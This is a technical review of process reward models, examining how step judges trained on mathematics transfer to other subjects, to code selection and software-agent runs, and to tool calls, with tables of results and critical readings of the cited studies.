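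Outside mathematics, VersaPRM, the judge trained on this data, gained 3.68 points over majority voting, compared with 1.10 for its starting point, LlamaPRM800K. It also beat majority voting in every group of subjects when used for best-of-N selection. The gain varied by subject and was 7.93 points in law but only 1.47 in history.

VersaPRM also improved on LlamaPRM800K by 3.47 points in mathematics, more than the 2.58 points it gained in other subjects. LlamaPRM800K's step labels already came entirely from mathematics, so some of the benefit probably came from adapting to multiple-choice questions and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's writing style rather than from covering new subjects.

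To separate the effect of familiarity with the format from that of subject diversity, Zeng and colleagues trained LlamaPRM800K separately on two smaller sets of equal size, with the same exposure to the format. One set contained only the mathematics questions from the new data, and the other was a random sample from all subjects. The judge trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better even in mathematics. Familiarity with the format therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the test does not measure how much it contributes. Lee and colleagues later compared four judge types on the same subjects and also found that classifiers did much worse when trained on one subject alone. But their single-subject judges had far less data as well, so the result doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of data size.

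Earlier mathematical training still helped, mainly in mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues skipped PRM800K and trained the plain Llama model directly on the new data, the judge was worse in mathematics and about as good in other subjects. This supports the conclusion that a judge trained first on mathematics keeps that skill while it learns other subjects. Zeng and colleagues go further and conclude that mathematical data prepares a judge to make better use of data from other subjects. A version built on Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialised in mathematics, did worse than VersaPRM, which they attribute to the base model's weaker general knowledge.

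The benefit is less clear when the task is to find errors. In tests by Sun and colleagues, VersaPRM had the highest F1 of any trained judge in biology but trailed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in physics and chemistry. The two judges have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

### How far to trust the labels

Zeng and colleagues checked their labels by hand on 30 questions, using one solution marked correct and two marked incorrect for each. They agreed with the labeller on 83% of the solutions marked correct and 70% of those marked incorrect, and estimate from this that about 75% of the whole dataset is correctly labelled. They compare this with an estimate of around 80% for PRM800K. Because they checked only 90 solutions, the true figure for their dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to 85%.

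Even this accuracy depended on help that a judge does not normally get. When they removed both the definitions and the reference answer from the labeller's instructions, agreement on the solutions marked correct fell from 83% (25 of 30) to 7% (2 of 30). The labeller must have found fault with almost every solution, which would also explain why agreement on the solutions marked incorrect fell only from 70% to 62%. Since they removed both aids together, it isn't clear which one mattered more. A judge choosing among solutions to a new question has no reference answer, so the labeller's 83% is a poor guide to how the same model would perform as a prompted judge. Anyone who copies this procedure for another kind of task also needs reference answers to give the labeller.

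In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the step labels reached an F1 of 49.45 on held-out solutions from the same collection. A judge built on the same model but trained without step labels, using a method that infers the weakest step from the outcome, reached 46.01. The small gap suggests that the labels add little, possibly because the labeller relied heavily on the reference answer.

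Changing the labelling rule changes many of the labels. *ContextPRM* used another model, GPT-4o mini, to relabel the same 84,098 solutions according to whether each step was correct and followed from its context. The model found errors in 24.67% of the solutions previously marked correct, and placed the first error earlier in 57.04% of those already marked as containing an error. Some of these changes presumably correct mistakes in the old labels, and others reflect the stricter rule.

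The new labels alone improved the judge by less than a point in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics. A second change, which showed the judge only the question, the preceding step and the current step, added about one point on its own. Together, the two changes raised the gain over majority voting in those subjects to 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM, but lowered performance in mathematics by 2.2 points. A judge trained this way on psychology alone gained an average of 3.6 points, more than VersaPRM's 2.7 with all 14 subjects, while one trained on physics alone gained 1.7. Training on many subjects is apparently not the only way to get a judge to generalise, though these single-subject results rest on the same small test sets.

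### From medicine back to mathematics

Judges trained on medicine can appear to transfer surprisingly well to mathematics. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, built a medical test by inserting errors into sound clinical reasoning and having physicians review the results. The best mathematical PRM they tested caught 31.7% of the wrong steps. They then trained Qwen3-8B on medical labels only, which raised its F1 on ProcessBench from 10.8 to 55.3, close to the 56.5 of the Qwen judge trained on PRM800K.

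These results don't establish that medicine teaches a judge mathematics better than mathematics teaches it medicine, because the medical training may mostly have taught the model to express an existing ability as step scores. The untrained model scored 10.8 when it had to give its verdicts in the format of a step classifier, but Qwen3-8B scored 59.3 in tests by Sun and colleagues when given written instructions to find the first error. Transfer to mathematics also depended on the base model. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same medical data, it did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on the medical test but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench, less than half the score of the medically trained Qwen3-8B.

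## From mathematics to code

Programming tasks vary in how closely they resemble mathematics. Writing a short program to a complete specification is similar to solving a mathematics problem, because the judge can read everything relevant and tests check the result much as an answer key does. Fixing a bug in a large codebase is an agent task that involves dozens of actions and many files the judge never sees. Judges trained on mathematics have done well at choosing between short programs, but no published study seems to have tried one on work in large codebases.

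### Choosing between finished programs

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two step classifiers from the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematical solutions and the other on programming solutions. Each classifier then picked one program from several that a policy model had written. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote eight programs per problem, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote four, according to an earlier version of the paper.

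HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems require short Python functions, LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, and BigCodeBench tests the use of software libraries. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy model | Benchmark | One program | Majority voting | Mathematics judge | Code judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| | MBPP+ | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
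| | LiveCodeBench | 14.2 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | 49.0 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval+ | 82.9 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| | MBPP+ | 77.0 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | HumanEval+ | 84.8 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| | MBPP+ | 70.9 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 36.1 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
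| | BigCodeBench | 54.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

The mathematics judge beat majority voting in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.7 points over all 12. The code judge beat it in 10, with an average gain of 1.8 points. The mathematics judge's largest gain was on LiveCodeBench with the 7B policy model, where it added 7.0 points and the code judge added 3.1. With QwQ, the average gains shrank to 1.1 points for the mathematics judge and 0.8 for the code judge, and the two tied on LiveCodeBench.

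Chen and colleagues conclude that mathematical training prepares a judge for code about as well as training on code does, which is a fair reading of the table. They also say the mathematics judge generalises better, but the evidence for that is weaker. Its leads on HumanEval+ amount to three, four and six of the 164 problems, and on MBPP+ the code judge did better with two of the three policy models.

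These judges did better against majority voting than the mathematical PRMs that Zeng and colleagues tested on law, philosophy and other subjects. Those PRMs failed to beat majority voting in best-of-N selection. But majority voting is a weaker baseline on code, because correct programs rarely have the same text and so split the vote, while correct solutions to an equation end in the same number. Chen and colleagues define the vote only as the most frequent final answer and don't specify when two programs count as the same.

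*Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting two programs as the same only if they have identical structure once parsed. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In one test with 16 candidate programs per problem, majority voting solved 41.5% of HumanEval, while AceCodeRM-7B, an ORM trained on code, solved 56.1% by choosing from the same programs. A judge's gain over majority voting on code therefore isn't directly comparable with its gain in mathematics.

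### Do good solutions share a pattern?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the mathematics judge transfers because it prefers similar reasoning patterns in both domains. To test this, they measure how strongly each weight of a reference model F responds to a piece of text s:

$$A_i(s) = \left|\,\theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(\theta, s)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\right|$$

Here θᵢ is one weight, and the product roughly estimates how much the model's output would change if that weight were zero. Each response has a vector of these values, one for each weight. The similarity of two sets of responses is the sum of the cosine similarities between their vectors. Cosine similarity is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

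The comparison uses responses by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to mathematics and coding tasks, with and without selection by a judge.

| | All code responses | Selected code responses |
|---|---|---|
| All mathematics responses | 26.75 | 29.42 |
| Selected mathematics responses | 29.07 | 30.95 |

Selected responses are only 4.20 points more alike, and the values have no error bars. The formula adds similarities instead of averaging them, so it isn't clear what a point means. A more basic problem is the lack of a control. Selected responses are more often correct, and perhaps more complete and better organised, any of which could make them look alike. Choosing correct responses with an answer key or tests instead of a judge might raise the similarity just as much.

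The pattern of the values doesn't support the explanation either. Selecting only the mathematics responses adds 2.32 points and selecting only the code responses adds 2.67, for a sum of 4.99. Selecting both adds less than that sum, though one might expect it to add more if the judge were scoring the same quality in both domains. Chen and colleagues also show one solution in which the judge scored passages of rethinking highly. Scoring rethinking highly could help with selection even if the judge couldn't detect bugs.

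### Other explanations for the result

The mathematics judge had better labels. Its training data combined PRM800K with the Math-Shepherd data. Chen and colleagues had several language models check where the errors were, and kept only the steps on which all the models agreed. For the code data, they had language models write the solutions and label the steps, but describe no comparable filtering. They trained on 400,000 examples from each mathematical dataset but don't give the size of the code dataset.

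The paper's mathematical results suggest that the filtering matters, since a judge trained on the filtered data beat judges trained on the same number of examples from either source. A code judge with equally clean labels might outperform the mathematics judge. The table shows that good mathematical labels can be as useful for training as these particular code labels, which is helpful because code labels are harder to get.

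The judges also have about ten times as many parameters as the smallest policy model. Their base model, Qwen2.5-72B, could program before it was trained to judge, so some of the gain may come from the base model. Having Qwen2.5-72B choose among the same programs without judge training would show how much, but the comparison doesn't include this test. The mathematics judge's average gain over majority voting fell as the policy models got stronger, from 4.7 points with the 7B model to 2.4 with the 32B model and 1.1 with QwQ. The judge had fewer samples to choose from with QwQ, which may explain part of the drop.

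Chen and colleagues tested seven judge sizes in mathematics, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but reported code results only for the largest. Some evidence from smaller models also suggests that training on mathematics transfers to code. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models with 1.7 billion parameters learned to choose among whole solutions, and training on mathematics transferred better across domains than training on code. Khalifa and colleagues' reasoning judge, which was also trained on mathematics, did better than a step classifier on LiveCodeBench.

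Ahmadi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B during generation to decide which unfinished Python programs to continue. They tested two ways of discarding candidates. At least one final program was correct on 59.1% of HumanEval problems with one method and 63.4% with the other. Both methods used the mathematical judge, so the difference between them doesn't show whether the judge helped.

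Choosing a good program is a different skill from finding a faulty step, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they compared judges in mathematics. Chen and colleagues list locating errors among their aims, but their code results cover only choosing programs. They also don't compare their judges with an ORM, so it is unclear whether choosing programs requires step scores.

Judges that score the steps of a program are still rare. In September 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues looked for one with downloadable weights, but most of the code judges they found were outcome reward models (ORMs). They found two step judges, but neither both had a declared licence and had been shown to score the steps of short functions.

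### From programs to repositories

SWE-bench is the usual test of repository work. In each task, an agent gets a real GitHub issue and a copy of the project's code. The agent searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs tests, often over dozens of steps. Hidden tests then check its changes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

Most of these steps are very different from a line of algebra. In one set of runs, 75% of the steps only read something. Opening the wrong file may waste time or mislead the agent, but the command contains no false claim for a judge to catch.

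Tests give software agents feedback as they work, which a model writing out a mathematical solution doesn't get. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. A judge that treats every mistake as fatal would reject many runs that succeed.

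But tests are an imperfect measure of an agent's work. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-TRACE* that some tests give different results from run to run and others accept changes that miss the intended behaviour. A passing result also doesn't show whether the agent worked efficiently or made many pointless searches. These limitations are reasons to want a step judge for repository work, but they also make its training labels less reliable.

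The studies of software agents below use prompted judges or judges trained on agent runs. None includes a judge trained on mathematics, so a new test is needed to show whether Chen and colleagues' results extend to repository work.

### Step judges for software agents

Training a judge on the kind of task it will score doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. For *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a step classifier on more than 15,000 actions from SWE-bench runs. They labelled the actions using simple rules, which gave credit for commands that ran, relevant files opened, edits to the target file and tests passed, and deducted it for repetition. At each step the judge scored several possible actions, and the agent took the highest-scoring one.

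On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 57% without the judge and 51% with it. With the judge, it took fewer steps, 12.2 on average instead of 15.2, but the cost per task nearly doubled because of the extra candidates. A difference of six tasks could easily be chance, but the judge's scores also barely distinguished success from failure, averaging 0.4894 on solved tasks and 0.4818 on unsolved ones. The rules reward activity that looks like progress, but an agent can open the right file and still write the wrong fix.

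Han and colleagues base the labels on a rubric written for each issue. One model writes the rubric, which names the files and functions likely to matter, the kind of change expected and a reasonable number of steps. The judge then learns to rank pairs of complete trajectories under that rubric. Some pairs contrast a passing run with a failing one, and others contrast a well-conducted run with a clumsier one. During reinforcement learning, a passing run always receives a higher reward than a failing one, and the rubric score only affects the ranking among passing runs or among failing runs.

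At test time the same judge scores possible next actions in unfinished runs, although it was trained on finished ones. This shifts the judge's inputs even when the domain stays the same. The effect is worth measuring separately, because a judge that can rank two complete runs may be poor at predicting which of two file searches will be more useful.

Choosing among complete runs has produced modest gains. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, on labelled agent runs and used it to choose among existing attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The attempts it chose solved 78.0% of the 500 tasks, compared with 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone and 76.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best single agent. That is six more tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash solved, and three more than Gemini 3.0 Flash achieved when prompted to choose among the same runs.

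Scout also worked as an ORM in this test, because runs were selected by its estimate of the probability that the whole run was correct. *SWE-RM* (2025) does this by design, using a judge that reads a full trajectory and answers only yes or no. Gains in selecting software runs therefore provide little evidence about how well a model judges individual steps.

### What counts as a wrong step

Rahman and colleagues tested step judging directly by having people mark the first mistake in failed runs. On SWE-bench, six prompted judges picked the same step as the human labelers in 7.2% to 26.8% of cases, and the best judge came within three steps in 48.7%. The labelers agreed fairly well on where the mistake was (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so disagreement between them can't explain most of the judges' errors.

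Other researchers define the target differently. Rahman and colleagues judge a decision by what the agent knew at the time and exclude read-only steps. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators use hindsight, tracing the problem back from the failing test to the earliest decision that led to it. *TrajAudit* (2026) counts an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so exploring a wrong idea does not count as one. Moving a judge from one of these rules to another would be a label shift.

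*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares such labels with the agent's actual chance of success. The researchers replayed the recorded commands of failed SWE-bench runs to recreate the state after each step, then let the agent continue from each state many times. This applies the Monte Carlo method from mathematics to an environment that can be rebuilt. It took about 331 continuations per run, and the replay matched the original in 70 of 94 runs.

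Four prompted judges each marked the step they considered the first mistake in 47 failed runs. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where it fell most. Two of the judges, both GPT-6 models, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The results were similar for a weaker agent, whose chance of success did not fall at 63% of the marked steps.

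The judges may have been right about some of those steps, because they were looking for mistakes, and a mistake from which the agent usually recovers barely lowers its chance of success. Small drops in that chance are also hard to detect. With 16 continuations before a step and 16 after it, the minimum for these comparisons, a true drop from 0.4 to 0.3 would fail to show up about a third of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success declined gradually, with no single step responsible for half the loss, so asking for the exact step is a harsh test in those runs.

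Still, the mismatch follows a pattern. The decisive step, where the largest fall in successful continuations occurred, came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of the 47 runs. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps and edits only 6%, but edits made up 31% of the steps the judges marked. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong class, and successful continuations dropped from 9 in 32 to none. The instructions explain some of the mismatch, because Shen and colleagues gave the judges Rahman and colleagues' rubric, which excludes passive reads. A judge trained to find false statements in algebra would probably have the same difficulty, because the search is valid and the error lies in what the agent concludes from it.

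The choice of target affects what the judge is useful for. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting the agent once a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing would raise success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the steps the judges marked would instead lower success by 0.03 to 0.08. The 0.57 estimate assumes that the agent never abandons a run that would have succeeded, and finding the right moment to restart took hundreds of continuations. It is therefore better read as an upper limit for future judges than as what a working method can achieve now.

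## From mathematics to tool calls

Nobody seems to have tried a judge trained on mathematics on work in large codebases, but Li and colleagues have tried three on tool calls. A tool call names a function and gives its arguments, such as a search query or a file name. A program then runs the call and returns a result. A call can be as short and precise as a line of algebra, but whether it is right depends on what the tool accepts and what earlier calls have changed.

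### How the benchmark pairs right and wrong actions

Li and colleagues took the tasks in ToolPRMBench from four older benchmarks. GTA tests general tool use, and ToolTalk tests tool use in conversation. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) includes sessions in which an agent works in a simulated file system. In ToolSandbox, tool calls change a stored state that later calls depend on. Each test case contains the history, the two actions to choose between, and descriptions of the available tools.

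The wrong actions come from two sampling methods. In offline sampling, a model receives the reference solution up to some step and proposes the next action. If the proposal matches the reference in its tool name and main arguments, the researchers drop the step. Otherwise, they pair the two actions and mark the proposal as wrong. The proposal never runs, so each pair isolates a single mistake after a series of correct steps.

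For interactive benchmarks such as BFCL and ToolSandbox, the researchers use online sampling. A model attempts the whole task, and they keep only the runs that fail. A language model that can see the reference solution or a list of milestones then names the first wrong step and writes a corrected action. For ToolSandbox, this model is told to mark a step as wrong if the agent chooses the wrong tool or argument, gives the user an incorrect reply, or reaches the milestones out of order. A judge doesn't see the milestones, so it has to infer the required order from the task.

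Both methods can produce bad labels. The reference solution may not be the only valid one, and the annotating model may mark the wrong step as the error. Li and colleagues therefore used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku to check whether the action labeled correct was strictly better. They kept a pair if all three models rated that action strictly better and discarded it if none did. When the models disagreed, people checked some of the pairs. Human judgments agreed with 96 of 100 randomly sampled results from this filter.

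The paper reports 984 pairs, but the counts in its appendix add up to 987. The researchers used 542 to train their own judges, leaving 445 for testing: 118 from GTA, 86 from ToolTalk, 111 from BFCL and 130 from ToolSandbox.

### An average near chance

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. WebShepherd-8B is a step judge trained on web browsing, and the average gives each benchmark equal weight.

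| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Llemma-7B PRM | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
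| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| WebShepherd-8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

With 445 test pairs, the standard error of each average is about 2.4 points, so none of the three judges trained on mathematics is clearly better than guessing. The same is true of WebShepherd-8B, so training on one kind of agent task doesn't guarantee transfer to another.

However, these judges are not guessing at random, which would give a score of about 50% on every benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 29.7% on GTA and 69.4% on ToolTalk, with standard errors of about 5 points. Math-Shepherd shows the reverse pattern, with 59.3% on GTA and 33.6% on ToolTalk. Their scores must depend on something that tends to accompany the right action in one benchmark and the wrong action in the other. It could be the action's length, its format or how much ordinary prose it contains, but Li and colleagues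 don't test any of these.

The averages also don't show that Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, beats the mathematical judges on one half of the benchmark and does worse than them on the other. Which is the better judge of tool calls therefore depends on which half one trusts more. On GTA and ToolTalk together, Qwen3-8B averages 67.4% and the mathematical judges between 46.5% and 52.8%. On BFCL and ToolSandbox, Qwen3-8B averages 40.1% and the mathematical judges between 52.0% and 55.4%.

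### Uncertainty about the mathematical judges

One of the three mathematical judges may not be a step judge. Li and colleagues list "Qwen2.5-Math-7B" and cite the technical report on the Qwen2.5-Math models. That name belongs to a model that solves mathematics problems, while the step judge in the earlier comparisons is called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It isn't clear from the appendix which one they used. If they used the solver, its score isn't evidence about step judges. That would leave only Llemma and Math-Shepherd, which both date from 2024 or earlier, so the test might not include any of the stronger mathematical judges released since.

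Li and colleagues also don't explain how a judge that scores single steps chose between two actions. The standard prompt in their appendix shows both actions and asks for a written reason and a choice, which a step classifier can't give because it outputs only numbers. One solution is to score each action separately and pick the one with the higher score. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for the reward models it tests on tool calls.

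The omission affects how to read the low scores. If the researchers gave the mathematical judges the two-action prompt and counted unusable answers as errors, a judge could score well below 50% without favouring wrong actions. Even with separate scoring, a classifier trained on short lines of algebra has to read a long history full of structured data, and its result may depend on where the researchers mark the step boundaries. Li and colleagues' July 2026 version links to their code and data, so it should be possible to rerun the test with a named checkpoint and a stated rule.

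### A copy command and a puzzle about BFCL

An example from BFCL shows how much a judge may need to know about a tool. After an agent correctly finds the files with "test" in their names, the user asks it to copy the images and text files into a directory called backup_tests. Calling the copy command, cp, with the files' paths is wrong, and the right action is to call cd, which only changes the current directory.

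The wrong action could work on an ordinary computer, where cp normally accepts paths, but in BFCL's simulated file system cp works only on files and destinations in the current directory. To choose correctly, a judge has to find this restriction in the tool description, work out from the history which directory the agent is in, and recognise that the agent must first move to another directory. The wrong action contains no false statement or faulty inference, and it matches the user's request. Checking algebra gives a judge little practice at catching this kind of mistake.

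General models may even be at a disadvantage here, because their training data includes a great deal about how cp usually works. That might help explain why all ten general models that Li and colleagues prompted score below 50% on BFCL, from 30.1% to 47.2%. A judge that guesses could score as low as GPT-5's 44.1% by bad luck, but ten results below 50% suggest a systematic problem.

The result is stranger still because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had voted on which labelled pairs to keep, which should have raised their scores. When that vote was unanimous, both models had agreed that the labelled action was better. Yet as judges they chose the other action in more than half of the BFCL pairs. Perhaps many of the BFCL pairs came from split votes. The models may also answer differently when asked whether a particular action is better than when asked to choose between two. An error in the BFCL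 evaluation is also possible.

Wrong labels alone are an unlikely explanation. BFCL supplies more than a third of the pairs, so if most of its labels were wrong, people would probably have disagreed with far more than 4 of the 100 sampled results.

Two other benchmarks built from BFCL suggest that the difficulty lies in longer interactions. Agarwal and colleagues made 1,500 pairs from single-turn BFCL tasks, in which the agent responds to one request with no earlier calls to keep track of. A typical wrong call sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6. All six general models they prompted as judges scored above 80%.

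*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) included multi-turn conversations and took their wrong answers from stronger models. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 41.0% on the multi-turn tasks and between 55.0% and 91.4% on the other eight groups. The ten leading general models tested scored between 34.6% and 41.2% on the multi-turn tasks.

Those multi-turn scores resemble the BFCL column in ToolPRMBench, but they were scored under a stricter rule. Li, Tu and colleagues show each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and give credit only if the judge is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, so these models are above chance. Order doesn't affect reward models that give each answer a single score, so chance for them is 50%, and the best reach about 60%. Multi-turn BFCL tasks are evidently hard for every kind of judge, but the general models fall below chance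 only in ToolPRMBench.

### Picking from eight attempts

In the best-of-8 test by Li and colleagues, which used GTA and BFCL, judges with higher pairwise accuracy improved agents' results more, and judges below 50% often made them worse.

A simple model shows why 50% is the dividing line. Let q be the share of candidates that are right and a the judge's pairwise accuracy. Suppose the judge picks each right candidate with a probability proportional to a, and each wrong one with a probability proportional to 1 − a. The chance of picking a right candidate is then

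$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)(1-a)}$$

If a is 0.5, this equals q, the success rate of a single attempt. If 60% of the candidates are right, a judge with GPT-5's accuracy on GTA would raise success to 91%, while one with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy of 29.7% would lower it to 39%. These numbers are only illustrative because the wrong candidates in a real search will differ from those in the benchmark.

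The search results also offer some support for the BFCL labels. BFCL's own tests determine whether an attempt succeeds, independently of the labels in ToolPRMBench. Judges that agreed with those labels more often also helped the agent more, which would be unexpected if the labels were mostly noise. But the gains are apparently measured against an agent with no judge, which is an easier baseline than majority voting. Judges trained on mathematics often failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics.

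### The specialized judge

Li and colleagues also trained three judges from Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. The best one averages 78.6% over the four benchmarks, higher than GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and costs much less to run. The paper presents this as a specialized judge outperforming large general models. However, the 542 training pairs all came from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Training and testing share tools and the rules for those tools, although they have no tasks in common.

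The three judges differ in how they learned. The direct judge learned by supervised training, which means imitating correct answers, to name the better action without giving a reason. The explaining judge learned, also by supervised training, to write two to six sentences of reasoning first, copied from the style of GPT-5-mini. The third judge learned by reinforcement learning. For each pair it wrote eight answers with reasoning, and each answer earned a reward r of 1 if it picked the right action and 0 if not. The training method, GRPO, then weights each answer by comparing it with the others:

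$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If six of the eight answers are right, each right one has a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. When all eight are right or all are wrong, the rewards provide no training signal. Because only the choice earns a reward, the model can develop its own way of reaching the right one.

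The table separates the benchmarks that supplied training data from those that did not. The two-benchmark averages are recalculated from the published scores.

| Judge | GTA and ToolTalk (held out) | BFCL and ToolSandbox (used in training) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.9 | 34.0 | 49.4 |
| Direct judge, supervised | 51.6 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Explaining judge, supervised | 56.0 | 70.4 | 63.2 |
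| Reinforcement-learning judge | 79.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted | 92.3 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 88.4 | 58.1 | 73.2 |

All three large general models do better than the specialized judge on the held-out benchmarks. The judge trails Claude 4.5 Haiku by 13.3 points, which is too large a gap to be chance, and GPT-5 by 5.9 points, which could be chance. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku may have benefited from helping to filter the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scores 88.4% without having taken part in the filtering, although a newer Gemini model did take part.

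The specialized judge leads overall only because of BFCL, where it scores 86.4% and the large general models score between 40.8% and 45.9%. On ToolSandbox, which also supplied training data, it scores 70.0%, the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku and lower than the other two. On the benchmarks other than BFCL, it averages 76.0%, compared with 84.0% to 84.8% for the general models. Its advantage on BFCL could be very useful to someone whose agent uses those tools. It may have learned rules like the restriction on cp, but that wouldn't make it a better judge of tool calls in general.

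### Supervised training and the held-out benchmarks

Supervised training raised scores on BFCL and ToolSandbox but lowered them on the held-out benchmarks, from the untrained model's average of 64.9% to 51.6% for the direct judge and 56.0% for the explaining judge. Li and colleagues report these as relative drops of 20.4% and 13.6%, compared with a relative gain of 21.8% for reinforcement learning. They suggest that the supervised judges learned patterns specific to their training data.

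That is plausible after only 542 examples, but the direct judge may also have dropped because it had to answer immediately, while the untrained model had to write a reason before choosing. The two therefore differed in both training and the chance to reason. Almost all of the direct judge's loss was on GTA, where it fell from 63.5% to 38.1%. On ToolTalk it lost about a point.

The explaining judge wrote out its reasons and still lost 8 to 9 points on both held-out benchmarks. This fits the overfitting explanation better, though with about 200 held-out pairs the drop is less than two standard errors. The kind of mistake probably also differed between the training and held-out pairs. The training pairs came from interactive benchmarks, for which the researchers used online sampling, while the GTA and ToolTalk pairs appear to be offline, with a single mistake after a perfect history.

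Reinforcement learning may have repaired the damage rather than avoided it. The appendix lists its starting point as a supervised version of Qwen3-4B but doesn't specify which one. If that version was the direct judge, reinforcement learning on data from other benchmarks raised its GTA score from 38.1% to 84.7%. Such a large gain would suggest that the supervised model still had the ability to judge these calls. Training a judge by reinforcement learning alone would help show whether the supervised stage contributed anything.

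Li, Tu and colleagues report a related problem with a judge they trained to predict rule-based scores for single answers. It learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train judges to compare pairs of answers instead. These judges improved on BFCL tasks without training on BFCL, which supports the idea that this kind of training can carry over to new tools.

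Li and colleagues also created training data by having a language model insert errors into correct GTA and ToolTalk solutions. They report that training on this data brought relative gains of more than 22% on GTA for both the direct and the reinforcement-learning judge. On ToolTalk, the direct judge became slightly worse and the reinforcement-learning judge barely improved. A 22% relative gain would raise the 84.7% on GTA in their main results above 100%, so the gain must have started from a lower score, and it isn't clear how much the artificial data added to the best judge.

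### A second test with a mathematical judge

Other tests of judges on tool use mostly leave out mathematical judges. *ToolComp* (2025) provided 1,731 step labels for tasks that need several tools and used them to test general models. The best model, o1-preview, matched 80.18% of the labels. *ToolPRM* (2025), which is unrelated to ToolPRMBench, compares its judge with reward models trained on the same tool data. The human-labelled benchmark of Fan and colleagues covers 20 language models.

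*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It includes GenPRM-7B, a mathematical judge that writes out its reasoning, and tests it on agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. At each point the agent proposed four next steps, and the judge chose one. This is closer to real use than judging a fixed set of pairs, because every choice changes what the agent sees next.

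With Qwen3-32B as the agent, GenPRM-7B raised average accuracy from 29.5% to 32.2%. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, a benchmark of questions about websites, where it added 3.2 to 5.9 points, depending on difficulty. So a judge trained on mathematics can help a tool-using agent a little. But choosing steps by a simple confidence measure, with no trained judge, reached 32.8%. WebShepherd-8B reached only 30.0%. The judge that Lee, Prasad and colleagues trained on search tasks reached 38.8%, so a much larger gain was possible.

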